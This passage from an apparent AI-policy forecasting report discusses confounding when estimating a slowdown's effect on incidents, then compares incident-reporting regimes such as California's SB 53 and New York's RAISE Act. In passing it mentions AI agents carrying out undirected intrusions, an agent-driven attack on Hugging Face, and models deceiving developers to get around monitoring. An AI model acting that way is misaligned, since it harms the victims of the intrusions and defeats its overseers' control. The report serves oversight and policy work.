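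It is tempting to subtract one forecast from the other and call the difference the effect of a slowdown. The trouble is that slowdowns are more likely when AI already looks dangerous, so the two forecasts describe different situations as well as different policies. An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose 2027 is equally likely to be dangerous or mild, and that a slowdown halves the number of incidents either way:

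| Kind of year | Chance of a slowdown | Incidents without one | Incidents with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60% | 12 | 6 |
| Mild | 10% | 2 | 1 |

If a slowdown happens, the chance of a dangerous year is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%, and the expected number of incidents is 5.3. Without a slowdown, the chance is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9), or 31%, and the expected number is 5.1. A slowdown prevents half of the incidents, but the difference between these two correct forecasts suggests that it causes slightly more.

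Forecasters can reduce this problem by holding the level of danger fixed. They could answer both halves of question 10 twice, once with the added assumption that agents carry out fewer than three undirected intrusions in the first half of 2027, and once with the added assumption that they carry out three or more. In the example, these separate forecasts would reveal the halving. Some of the problem would remain, because governments and companies also act on private test results that forecasters cannot see. The best evidence would come from a slowdown whose timing was unrelated to recent danger, such as one caused by a law that took effect on a date legislators had chosen long before.

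### Who could settle these questions?

New laws will require developers to report some incidents to governments, but they will make little of that information public.

| Source | What it makes public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A yearly report with anonymised totals, first due on 1 January 2027 | Most break-ins, developers' names and the number of runs |
| New York's RAISE Act | A yearly report with anonymised totals from January 2028, and a list of large developers | Most break-ins, developers' names and the number of runs |
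| EU serious-incident reports | No public register known | A public count, and standard fields for agents |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Nothing in time for most of the questions | Figures for 2027 |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company and the evaluator agree to release | A duty to publish comparable figures |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, according to the text in AGORA. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only under the deception category, if at all. Reports under the current law will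 therefore be most complete for disasters that people would notice anyway. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that advocates want a lower threshold to cover hacks like the one on Hugging Face.

When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days from discovery to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the office's first yearly summary as due on 1 January 2027, but under SB 53 the summary covers incidents reviewed since the previous one, not those that occurred in a particular year. The law also allows companies to report under an equivalent federal standard if the office approves one, even if that standard does not require them to inform California. The state's total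 could therefore fall just because companies were reporting elsewhere.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the first yearly report isn't due until a year later. Adding its total to California's could count the same incident twice, and the anonymised reports would make duplicates hard to remove. New York could improve its system without a new law. The New York State Senate's text allows the yearly report to include other information the office considers relevant, and Morrison Foerster notes that the office can also add reporting and publication requirements.

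Pustozerova and colleagues describe two reporting routes in the EU. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems generally report to national authorities. The duty for high-risk systems formally applies from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for these systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. No standard exists for reporting security incidents that involve agents, so two companies could describe the same kind of break-in very differently.

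Illinois has a similar law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Audits under the law start in 2028 and could help with later versions of question 4 if auditors check how a company counts its runs, not just whether it has the right policies.

Evaluators who work inside a company could provide better data sooner, because they can see blocked attempts and runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic has promised to embed outside evaluators, but its redactions to METR's October assessment show that the public may not see what they find. An access agreement could prevent this by listing a few statistics that evaluators may always publish, such as the number of exposed runs, out-of-scope attempts and completed intrusions, and the median time to detection.

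California may go further. Governor Gavin Newsom's September order asked for recommendations on placing independent verifiers inside AI companies and on making incidents like the Hugging Face attack reportable, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The November recommendations include wider incident reporting and mandatory outside testing, but they are not yet law. If legislators adopt them during 2027, more incidents will then become public, so whoever settles question 1 should record which ones were disclosed only because of a new reporting requirement.

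Even a lower threshold would not provide all the data these questions need. California and New York ask for the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Bouke recommends that incident reports also give the number of agents, any channel they shared, how the agent got past its limits, whether it had a way to stop, and separate dates for the event, its detection and its disclosure. Those details would help settle questions 2 and 9. Question 4 also needs the number of exposed runs in which nothing happened. An incident report would not normally include that number, so for now answering the question depends on Anthropic choosing to publish it.
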